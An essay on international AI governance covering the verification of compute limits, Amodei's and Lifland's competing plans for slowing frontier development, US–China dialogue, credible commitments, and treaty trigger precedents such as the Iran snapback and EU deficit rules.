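The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a model above the limit. But it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, in two years 10^22 FLOP would be enough to match a model that takes 10^24 today. The draft also restricts research, mainly to slow this decline in the compute needed.

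Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, since both may happen in the same building. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a data centre training an AI's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from the outside. At first, governments could station inspectors beside the machines, as the MIRI draft proposes. On-chip devices would later let governments permit more uses with fewer visits, but the devices need further research, and governments might have to modify or retire the chips already in use.

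Putting monitoring devices only in new chips would not solve this. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year and every new chip has a monitoring device. After three years, seven eighths of the stock would be monitored, but the remaining eighth would be as large as the whole stock is today, which is enough to train today's models. Inspectors would have to find the old chips, which gets harder if owners have had years to resell or hide them.

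For these reasons, the gap between signing a commitment and being ready to carry it out is wider for states than for a single company. Two governments could quickly agree to a pause that takes effect only if a trigger is met, then discover when they needed it that neither could verify the other's chips. How late preparation can start depends on its slowest part, probably the search for old chips or the development of trusted devices. A useful early treaty would therefore set dates for the declarations, trial inspections and research, and treat a missed date as a breach.

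Governments can begin much of this work before they agree on whether to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, mostly researchers at the think tank Institute for Progress, say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI would outweigh the harm. They still recommend developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy, because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without that preparation. Under it, governments would first agree on when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and wider use of existing AI.

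### Amodei's ladder

Amodei wants to work towards an agreement with China one step at a time. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the steps in his September essay. The table adds what each country would need to find out about the other.

| Step | What the other country would need to know |
|---|---|
| Ban AI help with biological weapons | Whether models refuse such requests, including models nobody has released |
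| Test powerful models before release | Whether the tests took place and were adequate |
| Set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | How much AI is speeding up research inside companies |
| Pause worldwide | Whether anyone is training a forbidden model |

The lower steps would let officials practise working together and make it easier to add obligations later. But the difficulty rises unevenly. Amodei compares the speed limit to SALT, the talks in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. It also points to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.

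Amodei thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely because verification would be extremely difficult. A pause might be easier to verify than his speed limit if the parties switched off every large cluster, because inspectors could look for power use instead of judging how much an AI system had contributed to a research project. Verification would be harder if companies kept their clusters running to serve existing models, which is the kind of pause most people would find tolerable.

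Amodei also wants democracies to negotiate from a larger lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down. He supports chip export controls, protection against model theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models by training on their answers. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies have a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits later.

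A larger lead would let the US pause for longer without falling behind. But an agreement that waits three years for that lead would come too late to prevent the takeover of the internet that he feared would happen within 6 to 12 months.

China might also refuse to freeze a gap that the US had deliberately widened. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might therefore help an agreement more than export controls would. But export controls could still slow a follower that did not want to stop, and Amodei's case for them rests on that possibility.

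### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, would reverse Amodei's order. The day after Amodei's November essay was published, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious. The US would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, under either the group's own Plan A or Plan S, its name for the MIRI agreement.

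If talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the US would move to Plan B. It would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down by other means. The pause is therefore conditional, with a fallback in case China does not join.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, in which case American companies might get most of the time they need by slowing down without falling behind China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If he is right, an agreement with China is close to essential, because companies can't get enough time by slowing down within that lead.

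Lifland's group also estimated how much time Amodei's domestic measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, the domestic measures postpone dangerous capabilities by months, and Lifland thinks safety requires a delay of years.

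The weakest point in Lifland's plan is the period between the pause and the deal. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. If negotiations took eight months and Chinese developers kept moving at the American pace, the US would end the talks two months behind. China could exploit this by negotiating slowly. The US would need to decide in advance how long it would wait and what Chinese action, such as admitting inspectors, would justify waiting longer.

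### The US government's refusal and the talks with China

Donald Trump has rejected both approaches to slowing down. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he fears losing ground to China. He responded to Amodei's September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax", and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. A government that thinks second place is almost as bad as disaster has little reason to accept a pause.

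The reaction in China was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But Chinese researchers have looked more closely at the terms of a joint pause. A Fudan University page explains that the pause Anthropic discussed in June would be conditional, simultaneous and subject to verification, and would need both countries to take part.

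The governments have nevertheless started to talk about AI. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Amodei welcomed the incident-reporting channel in his November essay.

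The September announcements created a way to exchange warnings, but they set no common threshold and did not require either country to stop anything. A hotline is still useful preparation, because officials learn whom to call and reports of real incidents could help both governments agree on how to define a trigger. It is less useful if a government hides its worst incidents, which it may do until it can get something in return for disclosing them.

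### Making a promise believable to a rival

The US and China would each have to believe that the other would keep to a pause even when breaking it could bring enormous power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the related problem of how the US could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first out of fear. The methods it discusses also apply to a pause.

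One method is the costly signal, in which a state gives information about its intentions, or changes its own incentives, by accepting a loss. It can "tie its hands", like Schelling's house buyer, with a promise that will hurt it only if it breaks its word. Or it can give up something it won't get back whatever happens. The early pause Lifland wants would be the second kind, because the US would lose research time whether or not China later joined.

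AI weakens such signals. Suppose a state would lose 100 in reputation and trade by breaking a pause but would gain only 50 from doing so today, so it keeps its promise. If a later model would bring it 1,000, the same penalty no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state promises sincerely but then changes its leaders, or its leaders change their minds as great power comes within reach.

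The stronger method is called a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. For a pause, two governments might put their most powerful chips in data centres that can run only with both governments' digital keys. Neither could then restart training there alone, however much it stood to gain. The guarantee covers only the chips in those data centres, so a state with a large hidden stock would give up little. The governments would also have to hand over control at the same moment, since whichever went first would be vulnerable to the other.

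Patell and Guest consider some of the most effective mechanisms speculative because they depend on technology that does not yet exist. But they point out that a rival does not need certainty, and that a modest improvement in trust could be enough if the rival doubts that AI would bring decisive power or that the other side would use that power.

### Two triggers that governments agreed in advance

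Governments have tried automatic triggers before. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. The negotiators feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the Security Council. To prevent this, they let any state in the deal notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return.

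The US left the deal in 2018, then tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020. Nearly all the other Council members objected that the US was no longer a party, and they ignored its claim that the sanctions were back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions' return, but they refused to recognise it.

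The reversed vote worked as its designers intended, but it did not make anyone act promptly. Iran had openly exceeded the limits since 2019, after the American withdrawal, yet the Europeans waited to invoke the procedure until less than two months before it expired. The reversed vote also could not make unwilling states enforce the sanctions.

The European Union's deficit rules had the opposite default, because finance ministers had to vote for each step toward a penalty. Countries that adopted the euro had promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP or face a series of steps ending in fines. By 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, although Germany had been the main champion of the rules. Each could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. On 25 November the ministers failed to approve the next step, the last one before fines, and put both cases on hold.

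The EU's top court ruled in July 2004 that the ministers had no power to suspend the procedure in this way, but it did not make them adopt the step they had rejected. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. In 2011 they changed the voting rule so that a proposed fine would stand unless a large majority rejected it. This moved the decision to the European Commission, which starts the process by proposing a fine. In 2016 the Commission recommended that Spain and Portugal pay nothing for breaking the rules.

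The same choice would matter in an AI treaty. Suppose the US and China are each 60 percent likely to want a halt when the danger is real, and decide independently. If both must agree, they halt 36 percent of the time. If either can start the halt, they halt 84 percent of the time. But if each is also 10 percent likely to raise a false alarm, letting either start a halt raises the chance of an unnecessary one from 1 percent to 19 percent. The treaty could limit the harm from false alarms by letting either state start a 30-day halt and requiring both to extend it. A state that misused this right would also have to stop its own developers, unlike the US in 2020, which had nothing to lose by demanding sanctions on Iran. This penalty is weaker for a state that is behind, since it loses less from a halt than the leader does.

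An AI trigger would be harder to use than either precedent. Statisticians publish deficits, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but testers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Delay would also do more harm. Governments can reimpose sanctions years late and still put pressure on Iran, but a halt after someone has copied a dangerous model cannot remove the copies. The Council also restored UN sanctions that already existed in full, whereas no government has ever stopped AI training across a whole country.

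The balance of power is also less favourable to an AI halt. Iran had no vote in the Security Council, and the states that restored the sanctions were stronger. The US and China would be both the main targets of a halt and the only states able to enforce it on each other, so their position would be closer to that of France and Germany in 2003 than to Iran's. If both wanted to continue, smaller countries could declare that the trigger had been met but could do little to make either stop.
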